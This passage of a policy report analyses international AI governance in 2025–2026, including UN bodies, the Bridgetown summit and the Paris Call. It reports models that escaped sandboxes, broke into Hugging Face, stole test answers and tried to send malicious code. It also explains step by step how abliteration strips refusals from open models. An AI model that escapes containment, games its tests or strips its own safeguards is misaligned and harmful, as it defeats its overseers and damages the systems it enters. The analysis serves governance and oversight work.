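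The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations because its job is to summarise the evidence, and how much risk to accept is a political choice. This also helps experts from rival countries work on one text. They can agree that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, even if they disagree about whether to license developers. But it also lets governments welcome the science without acting on it. Later in the month that the 2026 edition appeared, governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention severe risk.

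## The UN scientific panel, the Global Dialogue and the Bridgetown summit

Yoshua Bengio also co-chairs a newer scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025, together with a yearly meeting for all member states called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make rules. In November 2026, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, António Guterres asked governments to go further, with a common framework for managing AI risks.

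### The resolutions of 2024 and 2025

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI in March 2024. The United States proposed it, and China was one of more than 120 co-sponsors. In a passage that resembles a red line, governments agreed that states should stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to human rights. But they did not define an undue risk or appoint anyone to identify such systems, so each government judges its own systems.

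China's resolution followed in July 2024, with American support. It mostly concerns help for developing countries, such as training and access to technology. Both resolutions leave out military AI, and the General Assembly adopted both without a vote. The United States and China could probably support each other's texts because neither required them to change anything.

That September, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of non-binding commitments on digital technology that included creating a scientific panel and a policy dialogue on AI. An advisory body convened by Guterres had recommended both. Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiations on the details, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025.

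| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, appointed for three years | All UN member states, with companies, academics and civil society |
| How often | One report a year, plus shorter briefs on single topics | Two days a year |
| What it produces | Assessments of existing research | A summary by two co-chairs |
| What it cannot do | Recommend policies or demand access to models | Negotiate or adopt binding rules |
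| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |

The Dialogue also has little money. The UN gave it no new funds from the regular budget, so it relies on voluntary contributions and existing staff (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The closest thing to a negotiation is due in 2027, when the co-chairs of the second Dialogue are to consult governments on shared priorities.

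The military exclusion is hard to apply because armies and civilians can use the same model. If a model finds flaws in banking software, the panel can study how criminals might exploit them, but not how an army might. For biological weapons, the panel likewise covers malicious use by private groups but leaves out whatever concerns the military. A threshold based on the panel's work could therefore cover the help a terrorist could get from a model but not the help a government laboratory could get from the same model.

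### Choosing the panel

More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 places on the panel. Guterres proposed a list, and the General Assembly approved it in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 countries did not vote. China, Russia and most American allies voted in favour.

The resolution allows at most two members of any nationality. The United States, China and Germany have two each, and eight members come from African countries. Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, who launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines five months before her appointment. Members serve in a personal capacity, so the two Americans can sit on the panel even though the US government voted against it, but they cannot make commitments on the government's behalf.

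This gives the panel a stronger claim to speak for scientists everywhere than any group a summit host could pick. It also gives governments a vote on the panel's members. According to CSIS, many Western states wanted independent experts chosen on merit during the negotiations, while developing countries put more weight on the role of states. They compromised by having Guterres choose the names and the General Assembly approve them.

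### The panel's first report

The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first full report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). Much like other reviewers of the companies' safety frameworks, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that developers set their own thresholds, with no standard evaluation or outside verification.

Government experts mostly see the test data developers choose to share. Medicines and aircraft go through rigorous independent assessment. The panel finds that without something similar for AI, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

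The panel also counted more than 40 types of existing governance instrument, from laws to codes of ethics, and found that they rarely include a way to measure whether they work. Some include only measures of inputs, and a count of filings with the OECD would be a measure of this kind.

The panel reports that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to attack with biological or chemical weapons, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. This is a fair summary of the evidence, but it gives little help to a minister who has to decide how much assistance from a model is too much. The panel calls this an "evidence dilemma" because by the time policymakers have the evidence, it may be too late to act on it.

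Much of this overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs and which the panel cites for the point about developers' goodwill, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. The panel adds the General Assembly's backing and a wider range, with more space for languages, children's rights and poorer countries. One of its examples is a translation system for Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

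The panel is supposed to avoid policy advice and mostly does, but it calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists. The panel correctly describes the existing forums as partial and irregular, but as a UN body it is not neutral on whether the UN should fill the gap.

A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become three to eight times as long between annual reports. The panel can publish briefs between reports, and it released one on 22 November, the day before the Bridgetown summit.

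The brief is about building countries' capacity to use and test AI. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a reprint from the UN's news service, reports that the brief recommends testing AI systems in a country's own languages to find where they "fall short or are unsafe". Models still perform far worse in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles.

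Even a small country could run a test like this. Its health ministry could ask nurses to check 200 translated instructions before clinics start using a system. If the system gets one instruction in 50 badly wrong, the nurses should find about four errors, enough to stop the purchase. Testing whether a model helps people make a pathogen is much harder because it takes specialists, secure facilities and usually the developer's cooperation. The brief's approach would therefore protect many patients but leave the testing for severe risks to a few governments.

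### The first Global Dialogue

Delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations from outside government attended. The EU diplomatic service's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* puts the number of countries at more than 170. None of the AI summits has produced a final text endorsed by nearly as many countries.

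Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That cannot be true if the AI summits count, because 89 countries had endorsed the New Delhi declaration by late February, leaving only about 104 UN members that had not. He may have had a narrower set of talks in mind. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, had earlier counted 118 countries not engaged in the major discussions on AI governance. Even if the true figure is lower, the Dialogue brought in many governments that other forums had left out.

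Two days is very little time for 163 delegations. If each had spoken for three minutes, the statements alone would have taken just over eight hours. Camelli and de Mooij had warned in January against filling the meeting with scripted national statements. They wanted governments to use the first two Dialogues to draw up a "roadmap" with six annexes, the first of which would be a common framework for evaluating frontier models.

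The Geneva meeting produced a summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four areas in which they saw governments and others beginning to agree:

- AI has great promise for development, but also wide-ranging effects that people must weigh against it.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, so poorer countries need investment and help.
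- Developers and governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, at every stage.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring everyone together.

None of the four mentions thresholds, red lines or the testing of frontier models. A co-chairs' summary is also not binding, and governments are not asked to sign it, so those that disagree do not have to object.

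The two leaders of the session on safe AI were much more specific. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), written with Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, argues that developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. It also calls for developers to publish their safety protocols and for incidents to be monitored and reported after release. The two leaders published this as their own position in September, and the co-chairs did not list it among the points of agreement.

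Finlay and Bogantes Zamora also proposed several steps that the UN could take at once, including a formal channel from the scientific panel to the Dialogue. The panel presents its findings at each Dialogue, but they say the scientists and diplomats still work on separate tracks. A channel would be more useful if governments used it to ask precise questions, such as which methods can measure how much a model helps a novice. The panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks from member states, and it could answer that question without recommending a threshold.

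Another proposal was a common "reference baseline" for safety, built from existing texts, including the OECD's principles, the G7 code and the Seoul commitments. It would be quick to assemble, and a country with no AI law could use it as a checklist. But it would not supply the agreed thresholds that the two leaders want, because none of those texts contains one. Governments would still have to decide on thresholds, which they have been postponing since 2024.

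### The call from Bridgetown

Guterres pressed harder in September, warning the leading AI powers against "a race to the bottom on AI safety", as Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026) reported. At that month's General Assembly meetings, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017.

He and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, then hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. According to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), more than 250 people from governments, companies, testing institutes and universities took part. As in Geneva, military AI was not on the agenda.

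At the close, Guterres called on governments to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" and named six elements. Governments already have something to build on for each element, and they also face a difficult decision on each.

| Element | What exists already | What governments would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Shared safety measures | The Seoul commitments and the G7 code | Which measures every developer must take |
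| Common approaches to testing | The testing network's guidance on automated tests | How to test for severe risks, and with how much effort |
| Clear safeguards and standards | Companies' own safety frameworks | When a safeguard is good enough |
| Basic transparency requirements | The OECD's voluntary questionnaire | Whether companies must answer, and who checks |
| Independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models | National institutes, which mostly need developers' consent | Who may inspect a model, and with what legal power |
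| Support for every country to apply the rest | A proposed UN fund for AI capacity | Who pays |

The list does not include thresholds or red lines. The next day Guterres told the Security Council that cooperation should include "common baselines for frontier AI systems", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Such baselines might include a threshold, but he does not appear to have proposed one.

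His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already lowered expectations. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) quotes him as saying that the framework is "not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries could use it to build their own systems for AI safety. This would make the framework easier to accept but difficult to combine with independent oversight, because each country would still decide whether inspectors have a legal right to test a model.

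The summit adopted no framework, and its organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome. It issued a Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which, according to Xinhua, urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity. Participants also proposed that countries share regional pools of AI chips. These measures would help countries use AI and might help them test it, but would not restrain the companies that build frontier models.

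The one-year target looks optimistic given the UN's record. After leaders agreed in September 2024 to create the panel and the Dialogue, the General Assembly took eleven months to adopt their terms and another five or six to appoint the panel, which published its first findings in July 2026. The process took just over 21 months, even though neither body has power over anyone.

Governments also have to decide where to negotiate. The next Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is the obvious place to discuss a framework, but its present terms do not allow it to adopt one. The General Assembly could pass a resolution that starts separate talks, or willing governments could start them without a resolution. Neither appears to have happened by early December 2026. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to pursue the target.

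### What small states want

Mottley said that small states often have no chance to influence the rules that affect them. The most concrete demand she supported was for a "kill switch" that would let her government cut off access to an AI company's models in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale", she said. She also agreed that a frontier company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados.

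Suppose a Barbadian bank uses a foreign company's AI agent to process payments, and the agent starts sending money to the wrong accounts. Under Mottley's condition, the bank or the government could end the agent's access at once, without waiting for the company. But the bank would also need staff or older software that could take over the payments, because otherwise customers might suffer more from the shutdown than from the fault.

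The switch would not help against an agent that a criminal runs from another country, because the bank has no contract to cancel. Compensation would matter more in that case, but a court would have to establish which model the criminal used and how far its developer was to blame, and the victim may know neither.

A right to switch a model off also does not guarantee continued access to it. Anthropic's foreign customers, for example, lost access in June. The panel points out that countries using open models avoid this risk, because the developer cannot take back a file that others have downloaded. For the same reason, the developer cannot stop anyone from misusing the model.

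Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company could refuse its terms. The Caribbean states would have more influence if they bought together, and a standard clause recommended by the UN would help even more. Governments could put such a clause in their own contracts without a treaty or anyone's permission, which makes it one of the more achievable ideas from the Bridgetown summit.

Many states lack the people to respond to an emergency. Gill, citing World Bank figures, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams in total and low-income countries have six. A warning from another government about a dangerous model is of limited use to a country with nobody to act on it. For these states, money for training and equipment is part of safety policy, though diplomats often treat it as a separate subject.

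### Whether the UN should lead

In Bridgetown, Guterres argued that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world. He also conceded that power is moving from states to a few companies and people, and that the UN and other institutions founded after the Second World War are not adequately equipped for this. Camelli and de Mooij similarly argue that only the UN can deal with safety, sovereignty and fairness in one place, though they accept that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards.

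CSIS analysts were more doubtful. They wrote in 2025 that the US rejection had greatly reduced the Dialogue's relevance in the near term, since global governance means little without the country that leads the technology. They also saw the resolution as a lowest common denominator and questioned whether the UN was the right place for substantial action. The Geneva summary supports the lowest-common-denominator criticism, since the co-chairs, with 163 delegations present, found agreement on principles that almost nobody disputes.

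Universal membership matters less for a first threshold for severe risk, because such a threshold mainly needs the consent of the few countries with frontier AI developers. Adding 150 other countries to the negotiation would not make the United States or China more willing to agree, and could make a detailed text harder to finish.

The UN can do technical work when its members want it to. Its civil aviation agency, ICAO, sets safety standards for nearly every country. ICAO's council can adopt a standard by a two-thirds vote, though a government that does not comply may file a notice of how its rules differ. But ICAO rests on a 1944 treaty that governments had a strong reason to join, because an airline cannot fly abroad unless other countries let it land. AI companies also sell across borders, so access to markets could give them a similar reason to accept common rules.

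The UN's best way around American opposition would be for the General Assembly to recommend common conditions for buying frontier AI, including proof of an independent test and the right to cut off a model. The Assembly cannot order a company to submit to testing, so each country would have to write the conditions into its own law. Nearly four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China, and companies would find it costly to ignore conditions that most of those countries enforced. But many of these countries want more access to AI, and a government short of computing power may be reluctant to turn away a supplier.

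## The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models and the Paris Call of 2026

Two texts from the autumn of 2026 dealt with frontier AI more directly than any summit declaration since Seoul. In September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. In November, a smaller group of governments and several AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Both followed a summer in which AI models broke into computers.

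### The break-ins of summer 2026

France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, describes the incidents in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI models got round the barriers meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a French-American platform where developers share models and data, and stole the answers to the exercise they were supposed to be solving. In a second series of incidents, several versions of Anthropic's Claude, which also should have had no internet access, entered a company's systems without permission and tried to send out malicious code under false identities.

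Barrot points out that both companies had promised to make their models more secure. He also thinks it would be naive to assume governments have heard about every such incident.

Most of the rules that governments have discussed mainly concern what a company must do before it releases a model, but the OpenAI case shows that a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. Compulsory testing would also create more opportunities for break-ins, because evaluators have to give a model tools and hard tasks to find out what it can do. Rules on testing therefore need to cover how securely the testers work.

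### The Call for Control

Norway's prime minister and Finland's president and prime minister head the list of signatories to *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September. Without naming a company, it refers to AI systems that have recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The leaders want AI to stay under human direction and control, and they make three requests:

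- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
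- UN member states should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The Call's request for mandatory testing is firmer than the Seoul commitments, under which companies only had to consider outside evaluation. But the request is addressed to companies, each of which can make a test mandatory only for itself, and the Call does not ask governments to pass a law.

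The Call mentions thresholds once, in its request to UN members, and does not specify any. It leaves open which capabilities would count, who would decide that a model had reached a threshold, and what governments could do once they had met.

The World Health Organization has a system of this kind for disease outbreaks. A government that detects an outbreak answers four questions: whether it seriously affects public health, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the organisation within 24 hours, and the director-general can then call a committee of experts. None of the questions contains a number, so a threshold for convening states can work without a precise measurement.

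An AI institution could begin with similar questions. The July break-in at Hugging Face was unusual and affected a platform with users in many countries, so it would easily have produced two yes answers. But a health ministry usually learns of an outbreak from its own hospitals, whereas a new model's developer is the first to know what the model can do. A rule copied from the health system would have to require companies to report test results as well as incidents to their governments. Otherwise states would meet only after something had gone wrong.

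#### Who signed it

The Finnish list has 22 names. One is Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission, and two are Finnish, so the list covers 20 countries. Stanciuc reported 21, probably by counting Finland twice. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Spain, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and they represent a wider range of regions than the G7. The Call remained open to other leaders. Two months later in Bridgetown, participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua. They were probably referring to the Call.

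Few of the companies the Call is about are based in the countries that signed it. Of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments, only Cohere, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are headquartered in a signatory country. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Half the members of the government testing network also did not sign.

France's absence is the oddest, and it made the headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Two days later, France raised the same subject at the UN Security Council, and in November it cited the Call with approval in its own declaration. France does not seem to have objected to the contents, so it may have preferred to lead its own initiative.

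### The Security Council meeting

The Council's presidency rotates monthly among its 15 members, and France held it in September. France called a high-level meeting on AI and international security for 23 September, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. Sam Altman of OpenAI attended in person, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face took part remotely. The Council can only invite outsiders to give it information, although Barrot writes that he summoned the three executives.

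The Council heard briefings at this meeting but does not appear to have adopted a resolution, which could have been binding, or any other text. The proposals in the table, from Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), are therefore the speakers' own.

| Speaker | Testing and standards | Incidents | Other proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | None reported | A common definition and a shared reporting mechanism | International agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
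| Sam Altman | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks | Fast, accurate reporting and classification; secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities and threats | No company should build a system without strong evidence that it can keep the system safe |
| Dario Amodei | Common global tests for misuse and loss of control | Notification of incidents that matter for global security | Narrow bans that every country can support; ways for states to verify one another's commitments |
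| Clément Delangue | Stronger global standards for monitoring incidents | Compulsory sharing of full agent traces | More use of open-source AI |

All four wanted better incident reporting, which is also where the OECD has done the most preparatory work. Delangue's version would be the hardest for companies to accept. An agent trace is a record of the steps an AI agent took, such as the commands it ran and the files it opened. Investigators could use one to reconstruct a break-in, but it might also contain customers' data or a working attack method, so publishing it in full would be risky. A rule could require companies to give the full trace to the victim and a government agency, and to publish an edited version.

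Delangue, speaking for the company that OpenAI's models had attacked, drew a different lesson from the attack than most of the others did. He warned against frightening stories about AI and said the greatest danger was an imbalance of power, both between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He thought keeping powerful models closed made this imbalance worse. Bengio also considered the concentration of power a major threat, along with catastrophic misuse and loss of control, but he wanted governments to restrain what developers build.

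Amodei's example of a narrow ban, on using AI to develop biological weapons, would add little to existing law unless it also covered the models themselves. His verification proposal is much more ambitious, because for states to check each other's commitments, inspectors from one country would need access to models in another, or at least to test results.

Altman's principle is the strictest of the proposals and resembles the burden of proof that red-line campaigners want to place on developers. If OpenAI had applied it strictly, the company would have had to show before July that it could contain the models that later broke into Hugging Face. Altman did not say who should judge the evidence. He had already told the G7 in June that countries needed an "international forum" to draw up rules and that safety should not be left to technology companies, as WOKV (2026) reported. In New York he added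 that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

Executives who ask for regulation have an argument with some merit. A company has less reason to stop if it expects its rivals to carry on, and a common rule would remove that obstacle. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its pledge to pause. The executives may also have selfish motives, since common rules would restrain their competitors and let them share the blame for accidents. The commitments their companies sign will be a better test of their sincerity than their calls for regulation.

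The United States and China, either of which could have vetoed a resolution, remained divided over whether AI needs global guardrails, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

### Britain's plan for the G20

In the same week, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. After the Paris meeting in November, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that Britain planned to bring international AI standards to the G20. Common testing would be a natural place to start, because Britain coordinated the network of government testers in 2026 and has one of its most experienced institutes.

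The G20 includes both the United States and China, and 18 of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments are based in its member countries. An agreement there would therefore cover more of the industry than any text from the G7 or the OECD. But the G20 works by consensus and has no staff of its own, so Burnham would need both governments' agreement and somebody to write the standard.

Banking offers a precedent. In 2009 the Basel Committee of banking regulators opened its membership to the rest of the G20, including China. In 2010 the G20's leaders endorsed the committee's new rules on how much capital banks must hold. If Britain followed that order, the testing network would have to admit China, or work with Chinese institutes in some other way, before leaders could be expected to endorse its methods. The network's American member has promised to advocate for US interests there, so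 inviting China would not be simple.

### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

Macron hosted the Paris meeting on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, many of them by video. Governments have published the resulting declaration under three titles: the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The French and Dutch versions include "verification" among the subjects on which the signatories want immediate results, but the Canadian version leaves the word out, and none of the three sets up a way to verify anything.

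The declaration cites the G7's Hiroshima Process, the Seoul commitments, the Security Council meeting and the Call for Control as groundwork. It does not mention thresholds or red lines. Its promises are more detailed than those of the September text, but most are qualified.

| Subject | Promise | Words that limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Governments, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks | "building on existing frameworks"; no date |
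| Results | They will publish findings in a standard format and create a public repository | "non-sensitive"; the repository "could encompass" test methods and results |
| Safety standards | They will ensure "strict compliance", with independent evaluation | Only standards that national authorities have "established or recognized" |
| Liability | Governments see a need for laws on who is responsible for large-scale damage | "recognize the need" |
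| Outside testing | Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"; "as appropriate"; "consistent with existing practices" |
| Shutdown | Developers will build ways to stop their models, including during training and internal use | "within their control" |
| Open models | Developers see a risk that people will remove safeguards | "acknowledge" |
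| Company governance | Developers will work on clear responsibilities and independent oversight | "committed to working on" |
| Incident alerts | All will share information on serious incidents and early signs of harm | "recognize the value"; "exploring whether" a new mechanism would help |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer confidential channels for concerns about systemic risks | "on reasonable grounds" |

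#### Testing and published results

The promise on outside testing has so many conditions that it is hard to see how a company could break it. A developer about to release a somewhat improved model could decide that outside evaluation is not appropriate for an update, or that the risk is too small to justify the delay. It could also point out that it has never let outsiders test its updates, so doing so would depart from existing practice. The declaration gives no one the authority to overrule the developer. It also does not require evaluation before release, which was the main demand of the Call for Control.

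Macron described the agreement in much firmer terms, just as the British government had done after the Seoul summit. According to *IA : Macron veut doter l’Europe d’un gigawatt de capacité de calcul* (Njeh, 2026), he said on 15 November that the agreement provided for independent audits before models are released, and that the auditors' conclusions would be public and available to every country.

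The exception for sensitive findings is necessary, but it could skew the public record. A company has no reason to hide a trial showing that its model gives novices no help with making a pathogen, but if the model raises their success rate from 10% to 25%, the company can call the result sensitive and withhold it. The repository would then contain mostly reassuring findings. The signatories could avoid this by always publishing the size of the effect and withholding only the tasks and the model's answers.

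The clause on safety standards has no "where appropriate" in it and sounds like the strongest in the text. Companies already have to comply with standards set by law, and the clause has no effect where the authorities have neither set nor recognised any. It could be useful where a government recognises a standard without passing a law. If Canada recognised the testing network's guidance, for instance, Cohere would have promised to follow it.

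#### Shutdown and open models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can stop it by cutting off users or switching off the machines. The words "within their control" exclude copies that other people have downloaded, which matters for Mistral and Black Forest Labs because both release open models. The wording would also exclude a model that had copied itself to someone else's computers, which is when people would most want a shutdown to work.

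Extending the promise to training and internal use is an improvement on earlier texts, given what happened in July. However, the declaration does not say when a developer should use its mechanism, and its examples include restrictions and pauses as well as full shutdowns.

The passage on open models mentions "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse requests. Someone with the model's files runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and records the numbers it computes internally. The average difference between the numbers for the two sets gives a pattern associated with refusal. The person then edits the model's parameters so that it can no longer produce that pattern. The edited model answers many requests it used to refuse and otherwise works much as before. Abliteration takes far less computation than training a model, so safeguards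 in an open model offer little protection against a capable attacker. The developers promised only to acknowledge the problem while preserving the benefits of open development.

#### Alerts and whistleblowers

The July break-in is a fair test of the alert system, because OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed. If a similar incident happened today, OpenAI should have a way to stop its models, but this would help only if somebody noticed the break-in while it was happening. Hugging Face would then need to know what the models had taken and how they got in. The section's opening line commits the signatories to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but on incidents they only recognise the value of sharing them promptly. The section sets no time limit and does not define a serious incident, so OpenAI could finish its own investigation before reporting the break-in. French and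 American officials might hear about it at the same time as the public.

The text covers serious harm and early signs of it. A company that took this seriously would report a model that tried and failed to leave its test environment.

Governments made their clearest promise to whistleblowers. An employee who believes a company is hiding a dangerous test result should be able to report it in confidence, without fear of legal or professional retaliation. A confidential channel is easy to set up, but protection from dismissal requires a law in the country where the employee works. Most of the staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft work in the United States, whose government did not sign. A Dutch agency could receive a report from an OpenAI researcher in San Francisco but could not stop the company from firing the researcher.

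### The number of signatories

The first list of signatories, from 9 November, has six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society organisations also signed, including SaferAI and Bengio's research group, LawZero. The Canadian government noted that the declaration was still open and that the list would change.

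By the next morning the Dutch government was listing nine countries, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom added, and nine companies, with Sakana AI missing. Its page dates all the signatures 9 November, so the three extra governments probably joined late that day or overnight. Sakana AI's absence is unexplained and may be an oversight.

On 23 November Macron said 18 leaders supported the Call. Some may have joined in the preceding two weeks, and one country can account for more than one leader, as Finland did with its two signatures on the September text. Nine is the safer figure for countries because those nine are named.

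The signatures of Britain, France and Japan brought in three G7 members that had not joined the Call for Control. But 15 of the 20 countries behind the September text, including Germany, Australia and Singapore, are not on the Dutch list, and neither is the European Commission.

Stanciuc reported that the most important non-signatories are the United States, China, Google and Meta. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but his government did not sign. Amazon, xAI and all the leading Chinese developers have not signed either. Several companies that signed have little to do with the dangers the text focuses on. Synthesia, for example, makes software that generates videos of people speaking.

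A separate charter on children and AI dates from the same week. Euronews' *Macron wants AI banned wherever it threatens children* (2026) reports that the president was pressing for such a ban at the time. Njeh reports that the charter provides for certification of models before children can use them. Its signatories include Australia, Britain, France, the European Commission, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The three American companies thus accepted a check before release for products aimed at children, but the text they signed on weapons and loss of control contains no such check.

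### The Paris Call and the Seoul commitments

Only five of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments signed the Paris Call: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Call does not cancel their Seoul commitments, so both apply to them.

| Point | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Each company sets its own | None | Weaker |
| Halting a model | No development or deployment if the risk stays too high | A means of shutting models down, with no rule on when to use it | Stronger on means, weaker on duty |
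| Outside testing | Companies consider it "as appropriate" | Companies support it "where appropriate" | Almost unchanged |
| Incident alerts | No specific promise | A general promise to share information | Stronger |
| Whistleblowers | Nothing | Confidential channels | Stronger |
| Deadline | The next summit | None | Weaker |
| Penalty | None | None | Unchanged |

The loss of the deadline may be more serious than it looks. METR and others could count how many companies had published a safety framework by February 2025 because the Seoul text specified both the document and the date. Without a deadline, nobody will be able to say that a Paris signatory is late with the common evaluation framework.

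The Paris Call improves on Seoul because governments and companies signed the same text. In Seoul the two groups made separate promises, and neither had to wait for or help the other. In Paris they took joint responsibility for the evaluation framework, but this also means each can blame the other if it never appears.

### Whether the Paris Call has any force

The French group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks force, and the wording supports that judgement. A signatory could do nothing for a year and break few identifiable promises, and no institution would be responsible for pointing that out.

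Diplomats usually defend vague wording by saying it attracts more signatories. Here it helped attract OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. With the two leading AI powers already absent, the governments that signed could have asked for a date or a definition of a serious incident without losing either of them, though they might have lost some of the companies.

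Ten days before the Paris meeting, Barrot had taken a more patient view, calling the Security Council session the first stage of an international effort at regulation that would take time but was irreversible. It is reasonable to call it a first stage, because the Call for Control, the Council meeting and the Paris Call came within seven weeks of one another, after two summits that had produced nothing on frontier risk. His claim that the effort is irreversible is harder to accept, because the ministers' Seoul plan for thresholds lapsed without anyone cancelling it, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause within three years of making it.

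Macron has gone further and proposed making market access depend on following the Paris principles. This is the most substantial reply to CeSIA, because it would affect companies that did not sign. Google and Meta can ignore a declaration without penalty, but they would be reluctant to lose their customers in France, Britain, Canada and Japan. The proposal would also help the companies that did sign, since they would no longer have to compete in those markets with rivals that skip independent testing.

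The present text could not serve as the condition, however. An official deciding whether to admit a model needs a clear yes-or-no test, and a commitment to support outside evaluation "where appropriate" is too vague to justify refusing one. Governments would have to decide which models need testing, who qualifies as an evaluator and how much access evaluators get. They would also have to set a threshold for the test results that keep a model out.

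## How voluntary terms passed into binding law

Defenders of non-binding agreements often argue that legislators later copy them. If so, it matters less that the OECD cannot bind anyone or that the Seoul commitments carry no penalty, because a parliament can adopt the wording and add a fine. The evidence supports this argument for one term, the OECD's definition of an AI system. It is weaker for the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul, and weaker still for the compute thresholds and bans that now have legal force.

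### The definition of an AI system

The OECD first defined an AI system in 2019 and revised the definition on 8 November 2023, according to its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act a month later. The OECD's new wording spread quickly.

| Text | What the system does | Outputs | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2023 | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness" |
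| EU AI Act, 2024 | The same | The same four | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy"; "may exhibit adaptiveness" |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | The same | The same four | The same as the OECD |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs" | No list | "varies in its level of autonomy" |

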